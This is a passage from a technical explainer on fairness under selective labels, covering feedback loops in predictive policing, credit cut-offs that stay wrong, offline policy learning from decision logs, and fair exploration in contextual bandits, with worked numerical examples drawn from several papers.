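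When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run share of patrols is random. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. When the rates differ even slightly, such as 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols going to B tends to 100%. From an even split, A gets 10 of every 21 new balls on average, or 47.6%. This lowers A's share of the urn, so the officer goes there less often and A's share of the new balls falls again.

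The theorem describes a limit that can take a long time to approach. By a rough calculation, if the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, A would still get about 30% of the patrols after 13 million patrols. The drift is much faster when the gap in crime rates is larger. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. By their standard, which allocates police in proportion to crime, the busier area should have received 57% of the patrols, but its share headed towards 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

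Crime reports from residents are a partial remedy because police receive them regardless of where officers patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols in the long run, close to 57%. However, the formula assumes that residents report crime at its true rate and that patrols don't affect what they report. A lender has no equivalent data unless another lender makes the loans it refused.

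The full remedy is to discard some of the discovered crimes. If officers go to A on 90% of days, the system drops 90% of the crimes they find in A and 10% of those they find in B. This is inverse propensity weighting done by deletion. With this filter, the simulated urn moved towards the correct shares. So did a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system that the Los Angeles police used, though its recommendations remained noisy. Without the correction for how often the officer went to each place, the urn model produced the loop even though the officer chose at random and every neighbourhood always had some chance of a visit.

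### Cut-offs that stay wrong

A credit cut-off involves no randomness, so the lender sees no outcomes for applicants below it, and even a perfect correction cannot fill that gap. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) examines a lender that starts with a cut-off that is too high, then trains a new model on the people it accepted. A rule that keeps rejecting everyone below the old cut-off fits those data just as well as a rule that accepts the applicants below it who would repay, so the lender has no evidence for preferring the better rule.

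Repeating the process may not help. Some learning methods adjust a rule only when it makes errors on the training data. If the cut-off is so strict that everyone who gets a loan repays, there are no errors and the method never lowers it. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that the resulting cut-offs never reach the best one, even when the best policy is a simple cut-off. Their proof formally assumes that the rule makes no errors in the whole population, but without a fairness constraint, such a rule would already be the best one. The argument works if the assumption applies only to accepted people.

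Kilbertus and colleagues illustrate the problem with data on FICO credit scores, which run from 300 to 820 in their example. A lender needs 70% of its loans repaid. It starts with a cut-off score, samples 10,000 applicants, fits a standard logistic model to the outcomes of those it accepts and uses the model for all later decisions. Starting cut-offs of 650 or more led to practically useless rules, and the researchers say that more data would not have fixed them. More lenient starts could lead to nearly optimal rules. The useless rules also satisfied demographic parity, presumably because they treated almost everyone alike, so a regulator who checked only acceptance rates would have seen nothing wrong.

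A randomised policy can recover if it gives every type of applicant some chance of acceptance. The lender can then use inverse propensity weighting to estimate how any other policy would perform. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that policies of this kind can come as close as desired to the best one. For example, the lender can accept everyone the best policy would accept and 1 in n of the rest, choosing n as large as needed. They also propose a "semi-logistic" policy, which accepts everyone above the model's current line and gives those below it a chance of acceptance that shrinks the further below they are. An applicant one unit below the line on the model's scale has a 27% chance, and one three units below has a 5% chance.

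In experiments by Kilbertus and colleagues on invented data, cut-offs got stuck while randomised policies found better rules. They also tested both on records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, where the policy decided whom to release and learned about re-arrest only for those people. Cut-offs did slightly better at first, but after about 100 rounds the randomised policies were ahead in total payoff, even counting what they had lost by exploring. The randomised policies also had smaller gaps in release rates between white and other defendants, although they were not designed to reduce them. Kilbertus and colleagues treated the records as ground truth, but note that some outcomes were probably missing from them.

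### Retraining on accepted people

Lenders often retrain their models on recent data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies what happens when that data covers only accepted applicants. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about, as when a loan improves the borrower's credit score. Under suitable conditions, repeated retraining on full data settles on a stable model. Without the outcomes of rejected applicants, retraining can go badly wrong, even if the population never changes.

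Their example has two types of applicant, x = −1 and x = 1. The first type makes up 90% of the population, and every applicant would repay. The lender's model estimates the chance of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ is between 0 and some maximum B, and the lender accepts anyone with an estimate of at least 50%.

If the lender could see every outcome, the best fit would be θ = 0. Every applicant would then have an estimate of exactly 50% and get a loan. But if the lender starts with any θ above zero, it accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so the best fit to their outcomes is the largest θ allowed. With B = 5, the model gives accepted applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and everyone else 0.7%. Retraining on the next batch gives the same result, so the lender keeps rejecting 90% of a population in which nobody would default. The example is artificial because the model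 has no constant term and so cannot represent that everyone repays. But it shows that all of a lender's borrowers can repay even when the lender is using the worst model available.

Valdrighi and colleagues' remedy is to keep rejected people in the training data, give each a range of possible repayment chances, and minimise a loss that allows for the worst case in that range. Outcomes for similar accepted people narrow the ranges. In a lending simulation with a penalty for differences between groups, this method came closer than four alternatives, including training on accepted people alone, to the model a lender would reach if it saw every outcome.

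Calculating the ranges requires knowing how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a lender using fixed cut-offs cannot learn this from the people it accepts. In their main experiments, they assume it is known. In a further test, they estimate it from a small number of randomly accepted applicants, which is a form of exploration.

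### The case against exploring on purpose

A doctor who gives a patient the drug that looks worse, in order to learn more about it, sacrifices that patient's interests to those of future patients. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) note in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* that people may regard such deliberate exploration as unfair. They ask how much a learner loses by being greedy, always choosing the option that looks best for the current case. If the cases vary enough, a greedy learner may collect the data it needs without deliberate exploration.

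Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, give a precise condition for this when there are two options and payoffs are a weighted sum of a person's features. Let u be any set of weights that the learner might come to believe in. The condition, "covariate diversity", requires a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every u,

smallest eigenvalue of E[x xᵀ · 1(u·x ≥ 0)] ≥ λ₀.

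The term 1(u·x ≥ 0) picks out the people whom the weights u favour, and the smallest eigenvalue measures how much information these people provide about the combination of features they reveal least about. The condition therefore means that however wrong the learner's current weights are, the people it chooses provide enough information to correct every weight.

Bastani and colleagues prove that under this condition, and if people do not cluster too closely around the true dividing line, the greedy learner's regret grows only with the logarithm of T, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve. They also cite a comparison by Bietti and co-authors in which the greedy method had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 data sets. Low overall regret is weak evidence about how a small group fares, since the learner could shut that group out without adding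 much to the total.

Kannan and colleagues assume less variety in the features. In their model, an adversary chooses the features, and then a small random disturbance with standard deviation σ changes each one. In each round the learner chooses among several candidates, for instance one applicant from each group. If a single formula predicts the payoff for all of them, the lender can learn something about every other applicant from any borrower. The greedy learner then needs no initial data, and its regret over T rounds grows at about √T/σ², ignoring the dependence on the number of features. *Structured Linear Contextual Bandits* (2020) reports a similar result for cases where the unknown weights have a known structure.

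If each group has its own formula, the greedy learner must start with some data on each. Kannan and colleagues prove that with too little, in some cases, its regret grows in proportion to T with constant probability. As in the ten-loan example, a group whose early results were unlucky looks worse than it is, so the learner rarely chooses its members and the estimate for that group rarely improves. The amount of initial data that is enough for their guarantee does not grow with T, but it includes a factor of 1/σ¹², which is a trillion at σ = 0.1.

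Their learner also has to choose someone in every round, so it always gets some data. A lender can reject everyone.

### Groups below every cut-off

Covariate diversity fails for many ordinary lending models. Bastani and colleagues point out that it rules out a constant term, which a lender normally includes to represent the base rate of repayment. If the estimated constant is low enough, the lender rejects everyone, so the eigenvalue that covariate diversity requires to be positive is zero.

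The same reasoning applies to a single group. Suppose the model has a feature that is 1 for members of group B and 0 for everyone else, with its own weight. If the lender's estimate of that weight is so low that no member of group B reaches the cut-off, everyone it accepts has a 0 for that feature. Their repayments then contain no information about the weight, however much the borrowers vary in income or age.

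How much individual estimates must vary for the lender to keep learning about a group depends on how far the group's average is below the approval threshold. Suppose the lender estimates that group B's members have a 60% chance of repaying on average, and it approves only people with at least an 80% chance. If the individual estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, about 23 members in every 1,000 will qualify, and their repayments can show that the lender has underestimated the group. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the threshold is ten standard deviations above the average, and essentially nobody will ever qualify.

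When the diversity condition fails, a greedy learner may still succeed by luck. Bastani and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability of this. The bound rises with the number of initial samples for each option and falls as outcomes become noisier. This is consistent with the ten-loan example, where the group with less early data was more likely to lose out.

They also propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts out greedy and checks whether it is still learning. For each option, it adds up x xᵀ over the people who received that option, and it switches to a method with deliberate exploration if the smallest eigenvalue of any of these sums falls below λ₀t/4 after t rounds. Suppose a lender has stopped lending to group B after ten loans. The smallest eigenvalue for the accepted cases is then at most 10, so with λ₀ = 0.01 the algorithm switches by about the 4,000th applicant. The check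 uses only borrowers' features, so the lender can discover that it has stopped learning about a group without knowing whether any rejected applicant would have repaid.

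## Can records of past decisions replace new exploration?

Some decision-makers cannot experiment. A court will not release defendants at random to see who returns for trial, and a bank may refuse loans it expects to lose money on. But they do have a log of past decisions, which lists each person's features, the decision and, for the people accepted, the outcome. Learning a policy from such a log without making any new decisions is called offline learning.

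### What the log must contain

Inverse propensity weighting requires that every type of applicant had some chance of acceptance, and that the decision was unrelated to repayment among people with the same recorded features. Liu and colleagues call these conditions overlap and missing at random.

A credit cut-off meets the second condition, because the score alone determines each decision, but fails the first. A loan officer who interviews people tends to meet the first condition but fail the second. The officer may accept some applicants of every recorded type, but for reasons that are not in the file. Liu and colleagues mention interviews, free text, documents and unlogged history as sources of such unrecorded information.

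Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records and 500 of them would repay. A loan officer interviews them all and accepts 200, of whom 160 repay. Each accepted person had a recorded acceptance probability of 1/5, so weighting counts each repaid loan five times and estimates that 800 applicants would repay, instead of 500. A larger log collected the same way would reduce the variance of this estimate but not its bias.

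The two conditions are hard to meet together. When two people with identical records got different decisions, the cause was either chance or something nobody recorded. Only differences caused by chance are useful for weighting, and the log doesn't show which differences those are unless it records a lottery.

For fairness, overlap usually has to hold within each group. If the officer accepted low-income applicants from group A but none from group B, the log has outcomes for low-income applicants but not for those in group B. Using group A's outcomes to predict theirs assumes that group makes no difference to repayment once income is known.

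### A policy only if it passes a test

Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, designed an algorithm called RobinHood for this setting. The user writes down a fairness constraint and an acceptable probability δ of violating it. RobinHood then works in two stages:

1. It searches one part of the log for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those it predicts will pass the test in stage 2.
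2. It uses the rest of the log to calculate an upper bound on that policy's disparity. If the bound is within the tolerance, it returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

The split matters because a search over many policies will find some that look fair on the search data by luck. The experiments used 40% of the training data for the search and 60% for the test. The search also doubles its margins of error to avoid choosing policies that would only just pass the test.

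The probability that RobinHood returns an unfair policy is at most δ. Returning nothing counts as fair, so an algorithm that never returned a policy would also meet this guarantee. A second theorem shows that if some policy satisfies the constraint by a margin, the probability that RobinHood returns a solution tends to 1 as the log grows. It may still return nothing on a finite log, so the user needs a fallback, such as a policy already known to be fair.

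The test can need a lot of data. Suppose the tolerance and δ are both 0.05 and the measured gap between two groups' rates is 0.02. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each value lies in a known range, gives each rate a margin of √(ln 40/(2m)) with m people per group. The two margins can total at most 0.03, which requires about 8,200 people per group. If the values carry weights of up to 20, their range is 20 times as wide and the test needs 400 times as many people, about 3.3 million per group. RobinHood can instead use Student's t-test, which needs at most about 4,300 people per group in the unweighted case but assumes that averages follow a bell curve.

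The guarantee also depends on unbiased estimates of the rates in the constraint, which a log without overlap can't provide. The earlier lender with a fixed rule had true positive rates of 0.75 and 0.45, but weighting estimates both as exactly 1. Because the values don't vary, the t-test's margin is zero, and RobinHood would certify the rule as perfectly fair.

Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on a tutoring system, German credit data and criminal records from Florida. RobinHood found fair policies that performed competitively with other bandit algorithms.

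### Putting a price on the gap

In *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) limit the gap between two groups' average rewards when the reward is a benefit to the person, such as collecting a prescription after a reminder. For a lender, the reward could be getting a loan and repaying it. In the earlier example, the averages are then 0.45 and 0.18. The lender can calculate these from its records because every rejection has a reward of zero. This constraint differs from equal opportunity. If the lender accepted 75% of the good applicants in each group, the averages would still differ, at 0.45 and 0.30, because a smaller share of group B's applicants are good.

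Their method penalizes the gap with a weight λ, which rises while one group is ahead by more than the tolerance and falls when the gap is within it. The learner multiplies rewards in the leading group by 1 − λ and rewards in the other by 1 + λ. At λ = 0.3, a benefit to someone in the leading group counts for 0.7 and the same benefit to someone in the other group for 1.3. Above λ = 1, the first multiplier is negative, and the learner would be rewarded for making people in the leading group worse off. Guo and colleagues point out this danger, which capping λ prevents.

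A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's predictions and corrects them with weighted errors from the log of past decisions. Suppose a model predicts that 7.5% of 800 rejected applicants would repay, and the lender accepts 40 of them at random. The model's predictions for those 40 add up to 3 repayments, but 11 people repay. Each person accepted stands for 20 applicants, so the correction is 20 × (11 − 3)/800 = 0.20, and the estimate becomes 27.5%. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the recorded acceptance probabilities are right. If none of the 800 had any chance of acceptance, there are no errors to weight, and the estimate stays at 7.5%.

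Guo and colleagues turned three classification data sets into logs by letting a logging rule choose one category per person and recording only whether that choice was correct. The table shows the average reward when the logging rule chose at random, with the gap between groups in brackets.

| Data and groups | Tolerance | No constraint | RobinHood | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use, by education | 0.03 | 0.53 (0.086) | 0.14 (0.024) | 0.52 (0.033) |
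| Drug use, by gender | 0.03 | 0.47 (0.081) | 0.12 (0.018) | 0.49 (0.046) |
| Income, by gender | 0.07 | 0.79 (0.165) | 0.76 (0.083) | 0.80 (0.061) |
| Income, by race | 0.05 | 0.81 (0.084) | 0.78 (0.035) | 0.80 (0.058) |
| Student grades, by parents' education | 0.07 | 0.61 (0.138) | 0.51 (0.042) | 0.61 (0.049) |

The new method gave up almost no reward, but its average gap exceeded the tolerance in six of the fifteen combinations of data, groups and logging rule, compared with five for RobinHood. Guo and colleagues describe RobinHood's search but not its option of returning nothing, so its averages may include policies that the full algorithm would have withheld. RobinHood's rewards on the drug data are also strangely low. Guessing at random among the four categories scores about 0.25, and in these data its gap was below 0.03. RobinHood's 0.14 therefore looks like the result of a failed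 search rather than of the fairness requirement.

They also applied their method to 320,120 records of prescription reminders. In the log, 73% of women and 69% of men responded. The estimated response rates were 80% and 73% under a policy trained without a constraint, and 79% and 75% under the constrained one. The pharmacy had sent each reminder as soon as the medicine was ready, and they treated that time as random. The estimates could be wrong if people whose medicine is ready in the evening differ from those whose medicine is ready in the morning in ways the records don't capture.

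### Pseudo-labels

Another option is to guess the missing outcomes, which biases the fairness measures if the guesses are wrong. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study a version of the problem in hospital records that count untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less, a model trained on the records underestimates how often people in that group are ill. A lender would make the same error by recording every rejected applicant as a defaulter.

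Suppose that patients with the same recorded features have the same chance of illness whatever their group, that testing depends only on those features and group, and that tests are always right. Results from tested patients in one group can then be used to estimate the risk of untested patients with the same features in another. Overlap is therefore needed only across the groups combined, meaning that patients with each set of features must have some chance of being tested in at least one group.

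Their method is a form of expectation-maximisation, which alternates between filling in missing data and refitting a model:

1. Train one model to predict illness, using tested patients only, and another to predict each patient's chance t of having a test.
2. Label each tested patient with the result and each untested patient with the first model's estimate, called a pseudo-label.
3. Retrain the illness model on everyone. It has to fit these labels, and its estimate multiplied by t also has to fit the recorded positives.
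4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

In step 3, the requirement about t lowers the estimates for untested patients, and does so more for those who were likely to be tested. It has no effect on patients with t = 0, and Chang and Wiens say that the method cannot learn about them.

The resulting estimates are better for ranking people than as probabilities. Suppose a type of patient has a true risk of 30%, and the model is flexible enough to fit each type separately. By a calculation from the published formula, the estimate settles at about 39% if doctors test one in ten of these patients and about 45% if they test nine in ten. A lender that needs 80% of its loans repaid could not compare such estimates directly with 80%.

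In one set of simulations, doctors tested 25% of patients, and one group was twice as likely to be tested but half as likely to be ill. Chang and Wiens measured accuracy by how often a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one, for which guessing scores 0.5. Their method scored 0.787, training on tested patients alone scored 0.815, and counting untested patients as healthy scored 0.657. Across many simulated populations, the largest gap between the two groups' accuracy curves was 0.060 for their method and 0.083 for training on tested patients alone. Every method left large gaps when doctors tested very few patients, and training on tested patients alone was enough when they tested most.

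They also predicted sepsis from the records of 5,301 intensive-care patients. About 90% had been tested, so the researchers hid some results according to invented testing rules and checked the predictions against the actual results. Their method scored 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on every result, though three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between Black and white patients.

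### Proving that a rule can be beaten

Liu and colleagues avoid guessing when the reasons for past decisions are unknown. They test whether a rule could be the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and they prove that checking one possible set of missing outcomes is enough. In that set, the rule is right about everyone whose outcome is missing. If another rule is still more accurate for both groups, and no less fair, it is better whatever the missing outcomes really are.

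Suppose a proposed algorithm would reject a certain type of applicant, and each group has 1,000 such people. In each group, loan officers accepted 600 of them in the past, and 550 repaid. In the worst case for lending, the other 400 would all have defaulted, so accepting all 1,000 would make 450 mistakes and rejecting them all would make 550. Accepting them therefore makes at least 100 fewer mistakes in each group, and both acceptance rates rise equally, so the gap between them stays the same. If only 450 of the 600 had repaid, the worst case would be 550 mistakes for accepting and 450 for rejecting, and the records alone could not show which choice is better.

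Worst-case bounds can't justify accepting a type of applicant that lenders mostly turned away. In the worst case, every rejected applicant would have defaulted, so accepting the whole type is more accurate than rejecting it only if more than half of all its applicants are known to have repaid. If lenders accepted only 20% of them, at most 20% are known to have repaid, even if every borrower did.

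Even these theorems require some overlap. Every type must include both accepted people who repaid and accepted people who defaulted, which rules out the log of a fixed cut-off. The bounds cover only demographic parity, and the method for handling their sampling error is still in development. Liu and colleagues have statistical tests for other measures, but those assume overlap and outcomes missing at random.

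### Lenient and strict judges

If several people make the decisions, differences in their strictness can serve as a natural experiment. Lakkaraju and co-authors used these differences to evaluate bail algorithms in their 2017 paper on selective labels, and Kleinberg and co-authors also applied the idea to bail decisions. The method requires courts to assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees similar defendants.

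Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 cases. The lenient one releases 900 people, of whom 90 fail to return to court. The strict one releases 700, of whom 56 fail to return. Researchers can test an algorithm on the lenient judge's 900, whose outcomes are all known, by having it detain the 200 it considers riskiest. If 40 of the remaining 700 failed to return, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The comparison works even if both judges relied on information missing from the records.

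The lenient judge's cases also narrow the range for the strict judge's true positive rate. The strict judge released 700 people, and 644 of them returned. From that judge's records alone, any number of the 300 people detained, from none to all, might also have returned, so the rate is between 0.68 and 1. The lenient judge's cases show that between 810 and 910 of every 1,000 people would return, which puts the rate between 0.71 and 0.80.

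This method does not show what the 100 people detained by the lenient judge would have done if released. It can test an algorithm that is stricter than the most lenient judge, but not one that would release people whom every judge detains. The records are least informative about groups that even lenient judges often detain. If the lenient judge detained 400 of every 1,000 defendants in one group and 20 of every 1,000 in another, the range of possible true positive rates for the first group would remain wide.

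In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the records contain all the relevant information. When experts all make the same decision about some type of case, there are few or no outcomes to reweight. They propose adding such cases to the training data with the experts' shared judgement as the outcome, if there is reason to think the agreement reflects expertise. But loan officers can also agree because they share a prejudice, and the added outcomes would then hide it.

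### When only new acceptances will do

Past records can be enough if decisions were made partly by a recorded lottery that gave every type of applicant in every group a chance of acceptance. They can also show that a stricter rule is better if some earlier decision-maker was more lenient. Neither condition holds for a group that lenders have always rejected, so no quantity of old records could provide the evidence that the forty random loans provide in the earlier example. New acceptances are also necessary when the applicants or the economy have changed since the records were made, because even perfectly weighted records describe the earlier population.

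The rule a lender adopts determines which outcomes its next log records. Liu and colleagues prove, under technical conditions, that any rule on the frontier between fairness and accuracy always accepts or always rejects each type of applicant. So even if a lender's old log was good enough to find such a rule, once the lender adopts it, it won't see whether the types of applicant it rejects would have repaid, just as a lender with a credit cut-off doesn't.

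## How can the learner explore without breaking a group constraint?

If a lender must keep two groups' false positive rates close in every round, the loans it makes to gather new outcomes also count towards those rates. The constraint therefore limits how the lender explores as well as its other lending.

The lender in the earlier example accepts 30% of the would-be defaulters in each group and has a tolerance of 0.05. To learn more about group B, it starts randomly accepting one in five of the group B applicants it would otherwise reject. This lets in a fifth of the remaining 70% of defaulters, so group B's false positive rate rises to 0.44 and the gap between the groups becomes 0.14, nearly three times the tolerance. If the lender changes nothing for group A, it can give group B's rejected applicants at most a 7% chance of a loan (0.05/0.70).

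If the lender gives rejected applicants in both groups the same extra chance ε of approval, the gap between the groups' false positive rates shrinks. Each rate f becomes f + ε(1 − f), which multiplies the gap by 1 − ε. Exploring both groups equally is therefore safe under this constraint, but it costs more than sampling only the group that the lender needs to learn about, as Das and colleagues' auditor does.

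Bechavod and colleagues built an algorithm that satisfies the constraint in every round. It accepts everyone at first, uses the outcomes to discard policies that look unfair, and then runs a bandit algorithm on the remaining policies. Their theorems are for false positive rates, and analogous results hold for true positive rates.

### Start by accepting everyone

For the first T₀ rounds the lender accepts every applicant. The false positive rate is then 100% in both groups, so the lender knows the gap is zero without knowing anything about the population. It also observes every outcome, so it has no missing data to correct for.

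Accepting everyone also equalises true positive rates and acceptance rates, but not necessarily accuracy. In the lender's population, it would be the correct decision for the 60% of group A and 40% of group B who would repay. A lender bound by accuracy parity could instead toss a fair coin for each applicant, which would be right half the time in any group and still let the lender see half the outcomes.

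After T₀ rounds, the lender estimates each candidate rule's false positive rate in each group by checking which of the people who defaulted the rule would have accepted. The lender keeps the policies with an estimated gap of at most γ + β, where β is a margin for sampling error. Bechavod and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the kept policies all have a true gap of at most γ + 2β and include the best policy with a gap of at most γ.

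The lender never revises this set. Outcomes from later rounds improve its estimates of how many mistakes each policy makes, but the algorithm does not use them to check fairness again. If a policy with a true gap of γ + 2β enters the set, the lender may still be using it in the last round, even though by then it could have detected the problem from its records.

### Why two rules are enough

The best fair policy is often a random mixture of fixed rules. A lender with 1,000 rules could mix them in infinitely many ways, and it needs reliable estimates for every mixture it might use. Bechavod and colleagues prove that some mixture of at most two rules is always as good as any other, which simplifies the problem.

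The proof represents each rule as a point on a plot, with its error rate on the horizontal axis and its gap (group A's false positive rate minus group B's) on the vertical axis. A mixture's error and gap are weighted averages of those of its rules, so the mixtures fill the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. The fairness constraint allows only the horizontal strip between −γ and γ. Moving left from any point inside the band reduces the error without changing the gap, so the best fair policy is on the band itself. It is either at a corner, which is a single rule, or on a straight stretch between two corners, which is a mixture of two rules.

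Here is an invented example with a tolerance of 0.05:

| | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Rule 2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| Accept everyone | 0.40 | 0 |

Rule 1 makes the fewest mistakes, but its gap is three times the tolerance. Rule 2 complies, with an error of 0.24. A lender that uses each rule half the time has a gap of 0.05 and an error of 0.21, which is lower than the error of any single rule that complies. The lender could also comply by mixing rule 1 with accepting everyone, but it could then use rule 1 only a third of the time, and its error would be 0.33.

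This method relies on the gap of a mixture of policies being the average of the gaps of its parts. This holds for false positive rates, because the number of would-be defaulters in a group does not depend on what the lender does, but not for the repayment rate among accepted people, because the policy determines how many people are accepted.

### Searching for the best fair policy

With a finite set of mixtures, the lender could run a standard bandit algorithm that keeps a separate weight for each mixture. This achieves the regret Bechavod and colleagues were aiming for, but it is impractical for most useful sets of rules. If an application has 50 yes-or-no features, there are 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) rules of the form "accept anyone who has all the features on this list".

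They assume instead that the lender has a program that takes a list of applicants, with a cost for accepting each and a cost for rejecting each, and returns the rule with the lowest total cost. The program can't handle a fairness constraint itself, so they adapt the method in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) to add one. The method is a game between two players. One picks the rule with the lowest cost, and the other puts a penalty on whichever side of the constraint that rule violates most. If group A's false positive rate is too high, the penalty raises the cost of accepting defaulters from group A and lowers the cost of accepting them from group B. The result is another problem of the same kind, which the program can solve. After enough steps, the average of the chosen rules is close to the best fair policy.

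Bechavod and colleagues change the method in two ways. They calculate the penalties from the T₀ people the lender accepted at the start, and the costs from the decisions it has made since. They also reduce the average, which may contain many rules, to a mixture of two.

They show that the penalty never needs to exceed 2 for each unit of excess gap. Suppose group A's false positive rate exceeds group B's by 0.02 more than the constraint allows. The lender can remove this excess by replacing 2% of its decisions with the rule "accept all of group B and none of group A", which adds at most 0.02 to its error. Removing a unit of excess gap therefore adds at most one unit of error, so under a penalty of 2 the lender does better by removing the excess. The argument requires the lender to have rules that depend on group membership alone, and American lending law generally forbids such rules for groups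 such as race and sex.

### Low regret and low variance

For the remaining rounds, Bechavod and colleagues adapt a bandit algorithm that Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues introduced in *Taming the Monster* (2014). In each round the learner gives a weight Q(π) to each policy in the fair set, draws one policy at random according to these weights and applies it to the applicant. The weights have to satisfy two conditions:

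- Low regret: the sum of Q(π) × b(π) over all policies is at most 4.
- Low variance: for every policy π, the average of 1/q(π, x) over past applicants x is at most 4 + b(π).

Here b(π) is a rescaled estimate, computed by inverse propensity weighting, of how much worse π is than the best policy in the set, and q(π, x) is the probability that the learner makes the same decision about applicant x as π.

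The low-regret condition keeps most of the weight on policies that seem to make few mistakes. The low-variance condition forces the learner to explore, because the weighted estimate for π is noisy if the learner rarely makes the decision that π would have made.

Suppose one type of applicant makes up 10% of the pool, and the learner accepts that type only 2% of the time. Consider a policy that would accept the type and that the learner almost always agrees with about everyone else. Its average of 1/q is about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9. If this policy looks like the best one so far, its b is zero and the limit is 4, so the learner has to raise the type's chance of acceptance to about 3.2%. If the policy looks bad enough to have a b of 2, the limit is 6 and the learner need not change anything. The learner thus concentrates its exploration on policies that could still turn out to be the best.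 Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with simpler methods that choose at random among all actions whenever they explore, and whose regret grows as T^(2/3).

To find suitable weights, the learner starts them all at zero. It uses the fair version of the program to find the policy that most violates the low-variance condition, then raises that policy's weight. Whenever the weights violate the low-regret condition, it shrinks them all. When both conditions hold, it gives any leftover weight to the policy with the lowest estimated error. The learner never has to list the policies, and since it uses only policies from the fair set, their weighted average is fair.

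To guarantee a minimum amount of exploration, the learner also ignores the weights with probability 2μ and tosses a fair coin instead, so every applicant has at least a μ chance of being accepted and at least a μ chance of being rejected. A coin accepts half the defaulters in each group, so this step can only reduce the gap between groups. The value of μ falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far.

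In 2014 Agarwal and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm, without a fairness constraint, on classifying 781,265 documents. After each choice it learned only whether it was right. It misclassified 5.3% of the documents, compared with 5.1% for a method that saw every correct answer, 8.1% for one that did all its exploring at the start, and 14.8% for one that chose at random a tenth of the time. The later comparison in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) was less favourable, ranking a variant of the algorithm third overall, behind the greedy learner and a method that favours options whose value is still uncertain.

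### Regret against fairness

The main theorem gives a regret of about √T, ignoring logarithms and the number of rules, while every policy's gap stays within γ plus an excess of about T^(−1/4). Bechavod and colleagues require δ, the probability that the fairness guarantee fails, to be at most 1/√T, because the regret could be as large as T if the fair set leaves out the best policy. With δ this small, such failures add at most T × 1/√T = √T to the expected regret.

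A lender can make the excess smaller by accepting everyone for longer. Estimates from T₀ applicants are off by about 1/√T₀, so accepting everyone for T^(2α) rounds gives an excess of about T^(−α). Those rounds can add as many as T^(2α) mistakes, and the bandit phase adds about √T. For any α from 1/4 to 1/2, the total can therefore grow as T^(2α).

The table shows the lender's options over a run of a million rounds, with all constants set to 1. The last column is for the simple strategy described earlier, in which the lender accepts everyone for the same number of rounds and then stops learning.

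| α | Excess over γ | Regret | Regret without the bandit phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| 1/3 | 0.010 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2/5 | 0.004 | 63,096 | 63,096 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the first row, the fairness constraint does not worsen the regret rate. Apple tasting has a regret of about √T even without such a constraint, and *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) explains why. A learner that normally rejects must occasionally accept to check whether accepting has become the better choice. If it starts a check with probability κ in each round, the checks add about κT to the regret, and the opportunities it misses between them add about 1/κ. The sum is smallest when κ is 1/√T. Over a million rounds, the learner checks about once every thousand rounds, and checks and missed opportunities each add about 1,000 to the regret.

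Reducing the excess from 0.032 to 0.01 multiplies the regret by ten. The bandit phase also stops helping at 0.01, since the last two columns are the same from the second row down. A lender that wants an excess of 0.01 or less over a million rounds will make most of its mistakes while accepting everyone, and learning afterwards doesn't improve the rate. In the last row, the lender accepts everyone for the entire run and never uses the fair policies it has identified.

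The excess can also add up. With α = 1/4, an excess of 0.032 in every round after the first thousand gives a positive total violation of about 31,600.

### Two populations that look alike

Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better trade-off. If a learner must keep the gap below T^(−α) in every round, then on some problem its regret against the best perfectly equal policy grows at least as fast as T^(2α).

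The proof uses two populations that differ only in group B and that a lender can hardly tell apart. Suppose the lender must keep the gap below 0.01. There are four types of applicant, equally common in both groups, and the table shows how many of each would repay.

| | Group A, either population | Group B, first population | Group B, second population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 54% | 46% | 54% |
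| Type 2 | 46% | 54% | 46% |
| Type 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Type 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The lender can accept everyone, reject everyone, or use one of two other rules. The "same" rule accepts types 1 and 3 in both groups. The "swapped" rule accepts types 1 and 3 in group A, and types 2 and 3 in group B.

| | Error, first population | Gap, first population | Error, second population | Gap, second population |
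|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Swapped rule | 0.23 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
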